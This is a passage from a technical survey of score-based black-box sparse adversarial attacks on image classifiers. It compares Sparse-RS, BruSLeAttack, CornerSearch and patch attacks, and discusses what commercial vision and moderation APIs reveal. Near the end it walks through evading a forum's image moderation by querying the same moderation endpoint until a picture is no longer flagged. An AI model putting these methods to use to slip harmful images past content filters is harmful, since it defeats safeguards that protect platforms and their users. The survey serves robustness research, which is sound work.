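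This is puzzling, because two bits allow only four different values. In the same paper, one small probe changed a class's probability by an average of 0.0002 for the CIFAR-10 model and 0.00000005 for the ImageNet model. If the four values were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, nearly all such probes would have returned identical scores. The experiment is good evidence that low precision alone need not stop an attack, but weak evidence about services that round to two decimals. It also didn't include ImageNet or sparse attacks. Rounding may well hinder sparse attacks less, since turning a pixel bright yellow should usually change the scores much more than a tiny probe does.

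### Estimating a gradient from scores

Instead of trying random changes, an attacker can use the scores to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute directly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the simplest formula, a finite difference:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)] / h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ selects one channel value of one pixel. Suppose the attacker raises a pixel's green value from 0.4000 to 0.4001 and the loss falls from 0.50000 to 0.49998. The estimated slope is −0.00002/0.0001, or −0.2, which suggests that raising the green value further would lower the loss.

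The attacker can reuse L(x) for every slope, so each channel value needs one further query. A complete gradient for an ImageNet picture of the usual size therefore takes 150,528 queries plus the shared one, about 15 times the 10,000 that Croce and colleagues allow for a whole untargeted attack. *ZOO* uses a more accurate formula that steps both ways from x and needs two queries per value, or 536,406 for a single gradient of one of its 299 by 299 pictures. To avoid this, it estimates only 128 slopes at a time.

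*ZOO* also sets h to 0.0001, but consecutive pixel values in an ordinary image file are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. An attacker who can upload only ordinary files could not submit a change that small and would have to use steps about 40 times larger.

A cheaper estimate shifts every value at once along a random direction u. The attacker measures the slope along u, multiplies u by it, and averages over m directions:

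ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ [L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x)] / μ · uᵢ

This takes m + 1 queries regardless of image size, but a small m gives a very noisy estimate. The probes also change far more than k pixels, which the threat model allows because only the final image has to stay within the pixel budget.

Croce and colleagues measured how much noise in the estimated gradients weakens an attack. They ran the white-box attack PGD₀ on two ImageNet networks with a budget of 50 pixels, first with true gradients and then with gradients estimated along random directions. The networks misclassified 87.0% and 81.2% of the test images with true gradients, but only 61.4% and 51.8% with estimated ones. Sparse-RS, which estimates no gradient, did better than both versions. Its lead over the version with true gradients can't be due to noise. Croce and colleagues attribute it to the pixel budget, which turns the search into a choice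 among separate sets of pixels, while gradient methods need a continuous range to move through.

### How papers count queries

Some papers calculate "average queries" over successful attacks only, while others include all attacked images and count each failure as using the full query limit. The choice can reverse a ranking, as shown by the results of Croce and colleagues on one ImageNet network, with a budget of 150 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries. They report averages over all images, and the last column is calculated from their figures by excluding the failures.

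| Attack | Success rate | Mean, all images | Median, all images | Mean, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 100% | 359 | 49 | 359 |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | 59.4% | 4,263 | 240 | about 340 |

PGD₀ looks slightly more efficient than Sparse-RS when queries are averaged over successful attacks only, but it failed on four images in ten. Those were the hard images, and its average excludes them. Sparse-RS succeeded on all of them, so its average includes the queries they took.

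The median Sparse-RS attack needed 49 queries, but a minority of difficult images raised the mean to 359. With a budget of 50 pixels on the other network, the gap was wider, with a median of 88 and a mean of 737. The attack failed on 2.4% of those images, and these failures contributed 240 queries to the mean of 737.

Counting each failure at the query limit has its own drawback, because the average then depends on the limit the researchers chose. On one network, at its 1% area setting, *STROKE* averaged 1,045 queries with a limit of 5,000 and 1,469 with a limit of 10,000. The attack had not become less efficient, and its success rate rose from 90.0% to 92.8%, but each remaining failure counted as 10,000 queries instead of 5,000.

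Several papers try to get round this:

- *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports both averages, with failures entered at 10,000 in the second.
- *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) also gives both, though it considers the average over successes more useful. It adds the area under the curve of success rate against queries, which doesn't let a few expensive images dominate.
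- *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) compares attacks on the images that the weakest attack managed to fool. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its method used 33% fewer queries than a rival called Bandits by the plain average, and 53% fewer on those shared images.

Comparing attacks on the same images is fairer, but it restricts the test to easy images. A curve of success against queries is probably the best single result to report, since a reader can pick any query budget and see for how many images the attack fooled the classifier within it.

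Query counts averaged only over successful attacks are hardest to interpret in tests of defences. *Random Logit Scaling* reports this kind of average. If a defence stops the attack on every difficult image, only the easy images remain in the average, so the count can fall even though the defence is working. The count is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate.

Papers also differ in the unit they count. *STROKE* counts rounds, in which each image still under attack receives at most one new candidate. For a single image, rounds and queries are nearly the same, apart from the first query on the clean image, which the algorithm leaves out of its count. *Dashed Line Defense* notes that other attacks may need several queries to produce one candidate. *ZOO* first got the bagel classified as a grand piano at iteration 15,227. Each iteration estimated 128 slopes at two queries apiece,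 so the attack had used about 3.9 million queries by then.

Croce and colleagues' query counts need similar care because two of them are lower than the number of images the classifier processes. Their budget for universal patches is 100,000 queries, but each query scores a patch on 30 images, so the classifier processes 3 million images. Their pixel tests include a rival attack, a version of JSMA with estimated gradients, that submits an extra image after every 10 queries to check whether it has succeeded. They don't count these checks, so a run that reaches the 10,000-query limit has sent about 11,000 images.

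## Choosing pixels from scores alone

An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 50,176 pixels, and the number of ways to choose 50 of them is

50,176! / (50! × 50,126!) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷⁰

If each chosen pixel may take any of the eight extreme colours, the number of possible images rises to about 5 × 10²¹⁵. An attacker with 10,000 queries sees the scores for 10,000 of them.

An attacker who has used the whole pixel budget must restore one pixel before changing another. The attacker cannot make this swap gradually, whereas a dense attack can take smaller steps. However, the attacker needs only a set of pixels that works, not the best one, and an undefended classifier often has many such sets.

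### Testing pixels one at a time

The greedy local search that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan published in 2016 tests the effect of changing one pixel at a time. The attacker first picks 10% of the pixels at random. For each one, the attacker submits a copy of the image with only that pixel changed and records the true class's probability. The attacker then alters the t pixels that lowered this probability most when tested. In later rounds, the attacker tests only pixels in small squares around those just altered. The search ends when the true class drops out of the classifier's top guesses or the attacker reaches the round limit.

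Searching near the last useful pixels makes sense if influential pixels lie close together, as they might when an object fills one part of a photograph. It also reduces the number of queries in later rounds. The first round on an ImageNet picture takes about 5,000 queries, but a round that searches squares 10 pixels wide around five altered pixels takes at most about 500. The attack altered about 0.5% of the pixels in an ImageNet picture on average, or roughly 250.

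A weakness of the search is that the attacker tests pixels with one change and then applies a different one. The test change can be very large, even pushing values outside the valid range. To apply the actual change, the attacker multiplies the pixel's values by a number between 0 and 2 and wraps any result outside the valid range back into it. A pixel that mattered in the test may matter much less after this milder change. The attacker also alters all t pixels without first checking that the combined change lowers the true class's probability.

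CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, first tests every pixel in each of the eight colours at the corners of the RGB colour cube. This phase takes eight queries per pixel, or 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for an ImageNet one. The ImageNet figure is 40 times the limit that Croce and colleagues later set for a whole untargeted attack. A second phase uses the resulting ranking to choose combinations of pixels.

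Because Croce and colleagues allowed CornerSearch about 600,000 queries per image, they ran it on only 100 images. With 50 changed pixels, it made their VGG and ResNet networks misclassify 82.0% and 72.0% of images. Sparse-RS reached 98.2% and 95.8% with 10,000 queries. The gap was far wider in targeted attacks with 150 pixels, where CornerSearch succeeded on 3.0% and 2.0% of images even with 450,000 queries. CornerSearch was built to change as few pixels as possible, so comparing success rates at a fixed pixel budget puts it at a disadvantage. But its pixel ranking probably also becomes less useful as the image changes, because it is based on each pixel's effect on the original image.

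### Evolving a population of candidates

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues searches for a position and a colour together. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's coordinates and three for its colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and improves them for up to 100 generations by differential evolution, a general method for optimising without gradients. In each generation it makes 400 new candidates with the formula

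x_new = x_a + 0.5 × (x_b − x_c)

Here x_a, x_b and x_c are three randomly chosen members of the current population. The attack compares each new candidate with one old candidate and keeps the one with the better class probability. At first the population is spread over the whole image, so the differences x_b − x_c are large and new candidates land far apart. Once the remaining candidates cluster around a few good positions, the differences shrink and the search becomes local.

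Su and colleagues report that changing one pixel was enough to push 67.97% of their CIFAR-10 test images into at least one wrong class, averaged over three networks. On ImageNet the figure was 16.04%, which is unsurprising because one pixel is a much smaller part of an ImageNet picture.

The CIFAR-10 result depended on a large query budget, since the attack could evaluate more than 360,000 candidates for one image. Vo and colleagues reran the attack with a limit of 1,000 queries, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a different network, and compared it with their own BruSLeAttack under the same limit.

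| Changed pixels | One-pixel attack and its extensions | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 41.9% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 86.4% |

BruSLeAttack's lead grows from 8 points with one pixel to 24 with five. Each extra pixel adds five numbers to each candidate in the evolutionary search, and averaging the positions of unrelated pixels probably gives the attacker little useful information.

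### Sparse-RS: swap a few pixels and keep what helps

Croce and colleagues built Sparse-RS on random search, a method from the 1960s that needs only a way to produce valid candidates and compare them. This suits the pixel limit well, because exchanging changed pixels for the same number of unchanged ones always leaves exactly k changed. The pixel version starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours. In each round of the query loop, the attacker makes a new candidate in two steps:

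1. Pick some of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours.
2. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.

The attacker keeps the swap only if the loss falls, and the swaps become smaller as the attack goes on.

Pixels that stay in the set keep their colours. To recolour a pixel, the attack has to remove it and later happen to choose it again with a different colour. This is rare on a large image, so the attack will usually replace a well-placed pixel that has a poor colour with a different pixel instead of recolouring it.

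A fixed schedule sets the size of the swaps. For an untargeted ImageNet attack with 150 pixels and 10,000 queries, it looks like this:

| Queries used | Share of the set swapped | Pixels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 15% | 22 or 23 |
| 50 to 199 | 7.5% | 11 |
| 200 to 499 | 6% | 9 |
| 500 to 999 | 5% | 7 or 8 |
| 1,000 to 1,999 | 3.75% | 6 |
| 2,000 to 3,999 | 3% | 4 or 5 |
| 4,000 to 5,999 | 2.5% | 4 |
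| 6,000 to 7,999 | 2% | 3 |
| 8,000 onwards | 1.5% | 2 |

Swapping many pixels at once can lower the loss quickly while the chosen set is still poor. Later, most of the set is useful, and replacing 22 pixels at once would almost certainly discard some good ones. The schedule scales to fit the attacker's query limit.

Croce and colleagues tested whether the schedule matters by fixing the swap size for the whole attack. Small fixed swaps still fooled the VGG network on most images but typically took more queries. The largest fixed swaps clearly lowered the success rate. At the extreme, the attack replaced the entire set every time, so it was drawing unrelated random sets until one worked. The starting share mattered less, and setting its parameter between 0.1 and 0.4 gave similar results.

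For the main comparison, the researchers drew 500 ImageNet validation images and attacked those that each network classified correctly. Few earlier black-box sparse attacks could handle images of this size, so two of the three rivals are white-box methods, PGD₀ and a version of JSMA, running on gradients estimated from scores. The third, ADMM, comes from *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*. It first looks for any successful change and then tries to reduce the number of pixels. These are the results on the VGG network, with failures counted as 10,000 queries:

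| Attack | Success, 50 pixels | Success, 150 pixels | Mean queries, 150 pixels | Median queries, 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 8.3% | 16.9% | 8,480 | 10,000 |
| JSMA with estimated gradients | 33.5% | 58.8% | 4,692 | 2,460 |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | 49.1% | 68.1% | 3,447 | 42 |
| Sparse-RS | 97.6% | 100% | 171 | 25 |

With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS needed at most 25 queries for half of the images. It was still making its largest swaps at that point and had had little time for refinement, so a random scatter of 150 brightly coloured pixels must already come close to fooling the network on these images. The harder images test the search better, and on those the competing attacks did far worse than Sparse-RS.

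The random seed had little effect on the overall results. In ten runs with different seeds, the success rate on VGG with 50 pixels averaged 97.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

Targeted attacks took far more queries. With 150 pixels, a random target class and a limit of 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% of images on VGG and 95.6% on ResNet. Its median was 4,914 queries on VGG, almost 200 times the untargeted median, and 6,960 on ResNet. PGD₀ with estimated gradients succeeded on only 0.4% and 1.4%, and the JSMA version never succeeded. Changing randomly scattered pixels may well make the classifier wrong, but it is unlikely to make it choose one particular class out of the 999 incorrect ones.

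### Why undoing bad swaps is enough

Sparse-RS has no information about why a swap helped, and it proposes each new swap at random. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a paper mainly about the white-box attack Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses a simple model to explain why random proposals still work.

In the model, an image has N pixels, of which γ are helpful. Each helpful pixel in the changed set lowers the margin by the same amount, and the other pixels do nothing. The attack succeeds once its set of k pixels contains r helpful ones. Suppose the set already contains j. A random one-pixel swap improves it only if the attacker removes an unhelpful pixel, which has probability (k − j)/k, and adds a helpful one, which has probability (γ − j)/(N − k). The expected wait for an improvement is one divided by the product of these probabilities. Adding the waits together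 gives the expected length of an attack that starts with no helpful pixels:

E[steps] = Σⱼ k(N − k) / [(k − j)(γ − j)],  for j from 0 to r − 1

The paper calculates this for a CIFAR-10 image with N = 1,024, k = 20, γ = 50 and r = 10. Adding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps. Adding the tenth takes about 45, because by then the attacker is more likely to remove a helpful pixel and fewer helpful ones remain outside the set. Adding all ten takes about 300 steps.

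An attacker who accepts every random swap has no way to hold on to helpful pixels. A random set of 20 contains about one on average, and the attacker needs ten at once. The probability that any given set succeeds is at most

(20 choose 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

This is one success in about 7 × 10⁷ steps. Both attackers propose swaps equally blindly, and the only difference is that one undoes the swaps that don't help.

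The model assumes that every pixel gets its best colour. If each helpful pixel worked in only one of the eight extreme colours, finding it would take eight times as long, and the total would be about 2,400 steps, which is still practical.

Croce and colleagues had already derived the same sum for a slightly different problem. For a linear classifier with d inputs, they calculated how many queries one-at-a-time swaps would take to find k inputs that all rank among the m most useful. With d = 150,528 and k = 150, their formula gives about 37 million queries to find the best 150 inputs, but about 8,500 if any 150 from the top 15,000 will do. Measuring every input separately would take about 150,000 queries, which is far fewer than random swapping needs to find the best set but far more than it needs to find a good one.

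The GRS paper tests the model on 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers by measuring, partway through attacks, the effects of adding one pixel, removing another, and doing both. The sum of the two separate effects closely matched the effect of the swap, with correlations between 0.95 and 1.00.

That is good evidence for single swaps, but it doesn't show that effects add up across a whole set. If they did, CornerSearch's complete ranking of pixels and colours would lead almost directly to the best 50, and its results were much weaker than that. The model's numbers therefore aren't reliable predictions for a particular image. The advantage of undoing bad moves is much better supported. When GRS had to accept every candidate, 9.1 to 29.2 more images in every hundred survived the attack, even though its proposals used gradients.

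### BruSLeAttack: remembering which pixels mattered

Sparse-RS discards the information in its failed queries. If removing a certain pixel has made the loss worse five times, the attack is no less likely to try removing it again. Vo and colleagues designed BruSLeAttack to keep a record of such failures.

The attack takes all its colours from one random synthetic image, so it searches only for the mask that marks which pixels to replace. It runs as follows:

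1. Generate the synthetic image and compute a dissimilarity map, which records how far each pixel's synthetic colour is from its original one.
2. Try ten random masks with k ones and start from the one with the lowest loss.
3. Decide how many of the current pixels to keep. This number rises during the attack, so the changes become smaller.
4. Draw the pixels to keep at random, favouring those with high influence weights.
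5. Fill the remaining places with pixels from outside the mask, favouring those with both a high weight and a high dissimilarity.
6. Submit the image and keep the new mask if the loss has fallen.
7. Update the influence weights and return to step 3.

The weights come from two counts for each pixel. The first, n, is the number of rounds in which the pixel was in the old mask, the new one or both. The second, a, is the number of times that the attack tried removing the pixel and the loss failed to fall. With the settings that Vo and colleagues use, the weight before scaling is

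α = (a + 0.01) / (n + 0.01)

Dividing each α by the sum of all of them gives the probabilities for the draws. (The paper's formula for a has the old and new masks the other way round, which would reward pixels for being added in failed attempts. Its text gives the version described here, which also fits the stated aim of keeping influential pixels.)

In this example, two pixels have each been in play for 20 rounds (n = 20). The attack has tried and failed five times to remove the first pixel (a = 5), so its α is 5.01/20.01, or about 0.25. It has tried and failed only once to remove the second, so that pixel's α is about 0.05. The first pixel is about five times as likely to be picked in each draw for the next mask. This advantage shrinks if the attack stops trying to remove the first pixel, because its n keeps rising while its a stays the same.

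For a pixel the attack has never used, both counts are zero and α is 1, its maximum. After one use with no failed removal, α drops to about 0.01. The attack therefore strongly favours untried pixels when it fills the empty places in the mask.

Vo and colleagues present the update as Bayesian. The probabilities have a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a list of probabilities that sum to one, and the attack uses its mean. A textbook update would add the number of times each outcome occurred. BruSLeAttack instead adds a score between −1 and 0, so the weights are perhaps better understood as a practical scoring rule. If the attack removes ten pixels together and the loss rises, it credits all ten, so the weights don't show which of them caused the rise.

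The dissimilarity map averages the difference between the original and synthetic colours over the three channels. For a reddish pixel (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), a synthetic red of (1, 0, 0) gives a dissimilarity of 0.1, while cyan, (0, 1, 1), gives 0.9. With equal influence weights, the attack is nine times as likely to choose the pixel if its synthetic colour is cyan. The reasoning is that a bigger change in colour should move the image further towards a different class.

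### How much the memory helps

Vo and colleagues compared BruSLeAttack with Sparse-RS in targeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images, with five random target classes for each. The networks included a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into square tiles and relates every tile to every other. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Pixels changed | Queries | ResNet-50: Sparse-RS | ResNet-50: BruSLeAttack | ViT: Sparse-RS | ViT: BruSLeAttack |
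|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,000 | 49.9% | 57.3% | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 79.1% | 82.7% | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% | 43.1% | 56.8% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% | 74.3% | 86.8% |

BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS was largest with 500 pixels. On the ResNet-50, the lead shrank from 19 points at 4,000 queries to 3 at 10,000, mainly because Sparse-RS was also approaching 100% success. On the transformer, BruSLeAttack was still 12.5 points ahead at 10,000 queries. Sparse-RS fits its swap schedule to the planned number of queries, so the 4,000-query figures may understate its performance if they come from runs planned for 10,000.

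The transformer was harder to fool with both attacks. In one example, changing 80 pixels made a ResNet-based network label a minibus as a warplane, while the transformer required 220. Vo and colleagues suggest that a transformer can use information from the whole image even in its early layers, which would limit the influence of a few scattered pixels.

In untargeted attacks, BruSLeAttack had a smaller advantage. With 20 changed pixels and 5,000 queries, it fooled the ResNet-50 on 72.4% of images, compared with 66.4% for Sparse-RS. On the transformer, the rates were almost equal, at 46.7% and 46.4%. With 100 pixels, both attacks fooled either network on more than 92% of images.

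BruSLeAttack differs from Sparse-RS in its colours, its memory and its dissimilarity map, so any of these might explain the improvement. To test the colours, Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS a fixed synthetic image. Fixed colours evidently don't help an attack that has no memory. With 500 pixels and 4,000 queries, the success rate of Sparse-RS on the ResNet-50 fell from 69.3% to 67.3%, far below BruSLeAttack's 88.6%.

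They tested the map by leaving it out, in a separate experiment with 500 pairs of an image and a target class:

| Pixels changed | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack without the map | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 38.4% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 78.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| 300 | 2,000 | 29.6% | 43.6% | 45.4% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 92.0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

With 300 pixels and few queries, the memory accounted for most of the gain. With 100 or 200 pixels and the full 10,000 queries, the attack without the map did no better than Sparse-RS. Adding the map raised the success rate by two to four percentage points, or 11 to 19 of the 500 attacks. An attacker with a small pixel budget and plenty of queries would therefore lose little by using the simpler Sparse-RS.

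Vo and colleagues also adapted SparseEvo, an evolutionary attack for the label-only setting, to use scores and a synthetic image. With 500 queries on CIFAR-10, the adapted attack reached targeted success rates of 54.8% with 10 pixels and 78.6% with 40, compared with 68.2% and 98.5% for BruSLeAttack. SparseEvo was designed to restore changed pixels once an image fools the classifier, and its way of combining candidates doesn't suit searching for a first successful image.

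### Limiting the size of each change

All these attacks tend to use extreme colours, which makes the altered pixels easy to see. SA-MOO, from Williams and Li's *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023), is designed to reduce both the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes. This is harder than the problem Sparse-RS solves, because a milder colour usually has less effect, so the attacker may need more pixels. SA-MOO uses an evolutionary search that gives priority to fooling the classifier. The black-box attack Pixle rearranges pixels already in the image, so it introduces no new colours.

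### Patches and frames

An attacker can also confine the changes to a square patch instead of placing each pixel separately. Croce and colleagues do this with Patch-RS, a version of Sparse-RS that searches for both the patch's position and its pattern. It begins with a black patch covered by 1,000 randomly coloured squares. In an untargeted attack, it proposes four changes to the pattern and then one to the position, and it keeps only changes that lower the loss. Each pattern change adds a coloured square, and later squares are smaller. The maximum shift in position also falls, from three-quarters of the image's width to zero by the end of the attack.

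Its targeted results show how much the attacker loses by keeping the pixels together. With patches of 40 by 40 pixels (1,600 in total) and a limit of 50,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 72.7% of images on VGG and 55.6% on ResNet. Sparse-RS changed only 150 scattered pixels and reached about 90% and 80% after 20,000 queries. Patch-RS still did far better than the two existing patch attacks tested with scores alone, the better of which succeeded on 23.9% and 18.4%.

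For a frame around the border, the positions are fixed and the attacker searches only for colours. The frame version of the attack proposes squares that partly overlap the frame and recolours only the pixels inside it. With frames two pixels wide and 10,000 queries, it fooled VGG on 90.2% of images and ResNet on 94.0%. An existing frame attack that estimates gradients reached 57.6% and 70.6%. A frame covers little or none of the main object, so hiding the object can't be the main reason for these errors.

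The universal patches that Croce and colleagues made with training images were much less consistent. Averaged over ten target classes, Patch-RS patches of 50 by 50 pixels pushed unseen pictures into the chosen class 70.8% of the time on VGG and 30.4% on ResNet. Success varied widely between classes. The rates for "digital clock" were 97.0% on VGG and 92.5% on ResNet, while those for "colobus", a kind of monkey, were 80.1% and 0.0%.

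### Irregular patches and strokes

IMPACT, a 2025 attack by Yang and colleagues, allows several irregularly shaped patches. According to *STROKE*, it searches for the patches' shapes and contents in two phases, using an evolutionary method. *STROKE* itself builds its changes from thin, filled rectangles, each with a centre, an angle, a length, a width and a colour.

In the first phase, the attacker adds rectangles one at a time, submitting 25 random proposals for each and keeping the best. For untargeted attacks at the nominal 1% setting, each rectangle is 24 pixels long and one pixel wide. Without overlap, about 21 rectangles would cover 1% of an ImageNet image, which would take roughly 520 queries. In the second phase, the attacker removes one rectangle at a time, tries 25 replacements and accepts those that improve the loss. This is much like the swap in Sparse-RS, but with whole rectangles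 instead of pixels.

The researchers reran the two rival attacks on the same hardware, with the same batching and method of counting queries. The target was a ResNet-50, with a limit of 10,000 rounds and a nominal area of 2%:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STROKE* | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

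*STROKE* limits only the average area over a batch, so the areas in this comparison are not strictly equal. This could explain part of its three-point lead over IMPACT.

*STROKE* was about 100 times as fast as IMPACT although both used about 800 queries, so nearly all of IMPACT's extra time must come from its own calculations between queries. The faster method helps a researcher who wants to attack thousands of images on a local model, but an attacker who pays a remote service for each query would gain much less.

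In a broader comparison without matched reruns, the better attack depended on the network and the goal. For targeted attacks at the nominal 2% setting with 10,000 queries, *STROKE* reports success rates for its rectangles of 80.0% on a VGG-16 and 70.8% on a vision transformer, against 35.4% and 48.2% for IMPACT's irregular patches. On the ResNet-50, IMPACT did better, with 57.8% against 43.0%.

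## The case that a score-only attacker is the realistic outsider

Companies that sell image recognition usually keep their models on their own servers. A customer uploads a picture and receives labels and scores, but not the model's weights. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan argued in 2016 that white-box attacks on such systems require insider knowledge. They thought it much more realistic to assume an attacker who can only submit images and see the output. Vo and colleagues make the same case, citing Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, whose models anyone can query but not inspect.

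An outsider could also try a transfer attack, which needs no scores. An early black-box attack by Papernot and colleagues queried the target for labels, trained a substitute network on them, and built adversarial examples on the substitute. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan object that this works only if those examples also fool the target. Their attack tests its changes on the target itself, so the attacker doesn't need to gather data or train a network. The same is true of Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, and of BruSLeAttack.

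None of these three attacks uses gradients, so an attacker can run the same program against a convolutional network or a transformer without knowing which kind of model is behind the service. *SoK*, the 2023 survey of black-box attacks, points out that gradient-free methods work even on models that have no gradients to estimate.

Vo and colleagues add that an attack that uses scores should need fewer queries than one that uses only labels, which makes it more practical to attack many images.

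All this assumes that an outsider can get scores for the classes the attack needs. The services' own documentation is the best place to check this.

### What image services return

*SoK* suggests that most real services would return scores for only a few likely classes, partly to save network traffic. Google Cloud Vision uses tens of thousands of labels, and an ordinary customer doesn't need a score for each. *SoK* describes complete score vectors as more plausible for models with few classes.

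Documentation from 2025 and 2026 largely agrees, but it also shows that callers can often ask for much more than the default:

- **Google Cloud Vision.** Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* describes ordinary labels, such as "tower", with scores from 0 to 1. Its SafeSearch feature, which looks for adult or violent content, gives only a verbal likelihood.
- **Amazon Rekognition.** According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, a caller can lower the confidence threshold for general labels to zero. AWS's *DetectCustomLabels* covers classifiers that customers train on their own classes.
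- **Clarifai.** Clarifai's *Prediction Parameters*, as it stood in November 2025, lets callers request a longer list or name the classes they want.
- **Image moderation.** OpenAI's *Moderation* and Microsoft's *Harm categories* describe services that check pictures for harmful content.

| Service | Default answer | What the caller can change | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision, labels | Google Cloud returns 10 results | number of results | score from 0 to 1 |
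| Google Cloud Vision, SafeSearch | all five categories | no finer scale | five bands, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", plus "unknown" |
| Amazon Rekognition, general labels | labels at 55% or above | threshold from 0 to 100%; at most 1,000 labels | percentage, with up to four decimals in the examples |
| Amazon Rekognition, custom labels | labels that pass their own thresholds | a threshold of 0 returns every label | percentage |
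| Clarifai, general recognition | top 20 classes | up to 200 classes, or classes chosen by name | about 16 digits in the example |
| OpenAI, moderation | all 13 categories, six of which support images | no need to widen the list | about 16 digits in the example |
| Microsoft, image moderation | severity in four categories | no finer scale for images | four levels: 0, 2, 4 and 6 |

None of these services returns only a label. *SoK* gives the example of a face-recognition tool that does, reporting just "match" or "mismatch", so an attacker could not run a score-based attack on it.

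Services that return numerical scores report them precisely enough for an attacker to see small improvements that rounding to two decimals would hide. A percentage given to four decimals shows changes as small as one in a million. PixelBin offers Google's labelling through its own service, and its documentation, *Google Vision DetectLabels*, shows scores such as 0.9838786. Clarifai's example program prints "train 1.00" and "station 1.00", but the raw response contains 0.9996053576469421 and 0.9980133771896362. The rounding happens in the customer's program, so an attacker can leave it out.

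Those 16 digits overstate the precision somewhat. Both Clarifai values are whole multiples of 2⁻²⁴, the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1, so the smallest visible change in that range is about 0.00000006. That is still precise enough for an attack that only needs to detect whether the loss went down.

Banded services give an attacker less feedback. If a picture has severity 4 for violence, the attacker sees no progress until a candidate lowers it to 2. Sparse-RS would discard every smaller improvement as a tie. Google Cloud gives stability across model upgrades, not security, as the reason for its bands, but they still withhold information from an attacker.

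### Attacking a list of labels

Scores from these services differ from the softmax probabilities in most experiments. In one of AWS's examples, a picture of a tulip receives the labels "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with 99.0562% confidence. The scores don't have to sum to 100%, and several labels can be right at once. An attacker therefore has to decide what counts as an error before choosing a loss.

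Hiding a correct label is the easier goal, because even a short list lets the attacker see the label's score while lowering it, until the label drops off. With Google's default of ten results, the attacker would have to push the label out of the top ten, much as in Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's stricter goal. But removing "tulip" may achieve little if "flower" stays. Rekognition also returns a label's broader categories, so a picture of a car comes back as "car", "vehicle" and "transportation".

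Promoting a chosen wrong label is harder because that label may not be on the list at the start. Clarifai removes this obstacle by letting a caller request the score of any class the model knows. Rekognition can restrict its answer to named labels, which should have the same effect when combined with a threshold of zero, although AWS doesn't promise a score for every label in every picture. The default list of top labels may therefore reveal much less than a caller can get on request.

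The documentation also suggests that the classifier may change during an attack. Rekognition returns the version number of its labelling model with each answer, so an attacker can tell when AWS has replaced the model and measure the loss of the best image found so far again. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that rules based on particular scores may need adjusting. An altered picture that gets past the model may stop working after an upgrade.

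### Who receives the scores

The custom-trained classifiers come closest to returning the full score vector assumed in the experiments, but an outsider usually can't query them directly. To call a Rekognition custom model, a user needs the owner's permission and the model's identifier. Clarifai's walkthrough for custom models shows a private two-class model whose default settings would return both scores. The complete vector goes to the company that trained the model or to someone it has authorised. An outsider sees only what that company's website or app passes on, which might be a single word.

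Moderation endpoints fit the argument better. Suppose a forum sends every uploaded picture to OpenAI's moderation model and rejects any that the model flags. The forum tells the uploader only "accepted" or "rejected". But an attacker can open a separate OpenAI account, send the picture to the same model and read all the scores. After finding a version that the model doesn't flag, the attacker uploads it to the forum once. This attack uses scores even though the forum never reveals any, and it doesn't rely on transfer because the attacker queried the same model that the forum uses.

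In one of OpenAI's examples, the model scores a frame from a war film 0.860 for violence and 0.377 for graphic violence, and flags only violence. An attacker could use the violence score as the loss and stop when the flag disappears, while checking that no other category has become flagged. The endpoint is free, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) confirms that it returns both the flags and the scores and has a rate limit.

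The attacker would still have to know or guess which service the forum uses. The forum must also pass the picture on unaltered and rely on OpenAI's flags, because a forum with a stricter threshold of its own could reject a picture that the endpoint doesn't flag. Of the three companies whose safety filters appear in the table, Google and Microsoft return only bands rather than exact scores.

### Sealed models and general-purpose models

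Full scores and unlimited queries are most plausible when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. A company may ship a classifier inside a secure enclave, such as Intel's SGX, which is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted. The computer's owner can feed in images and read the answers but can't extract the weights. *SoK* calls this the most concrete example of unlimited black-box access and suggests that such a model may also return the complete score vector.

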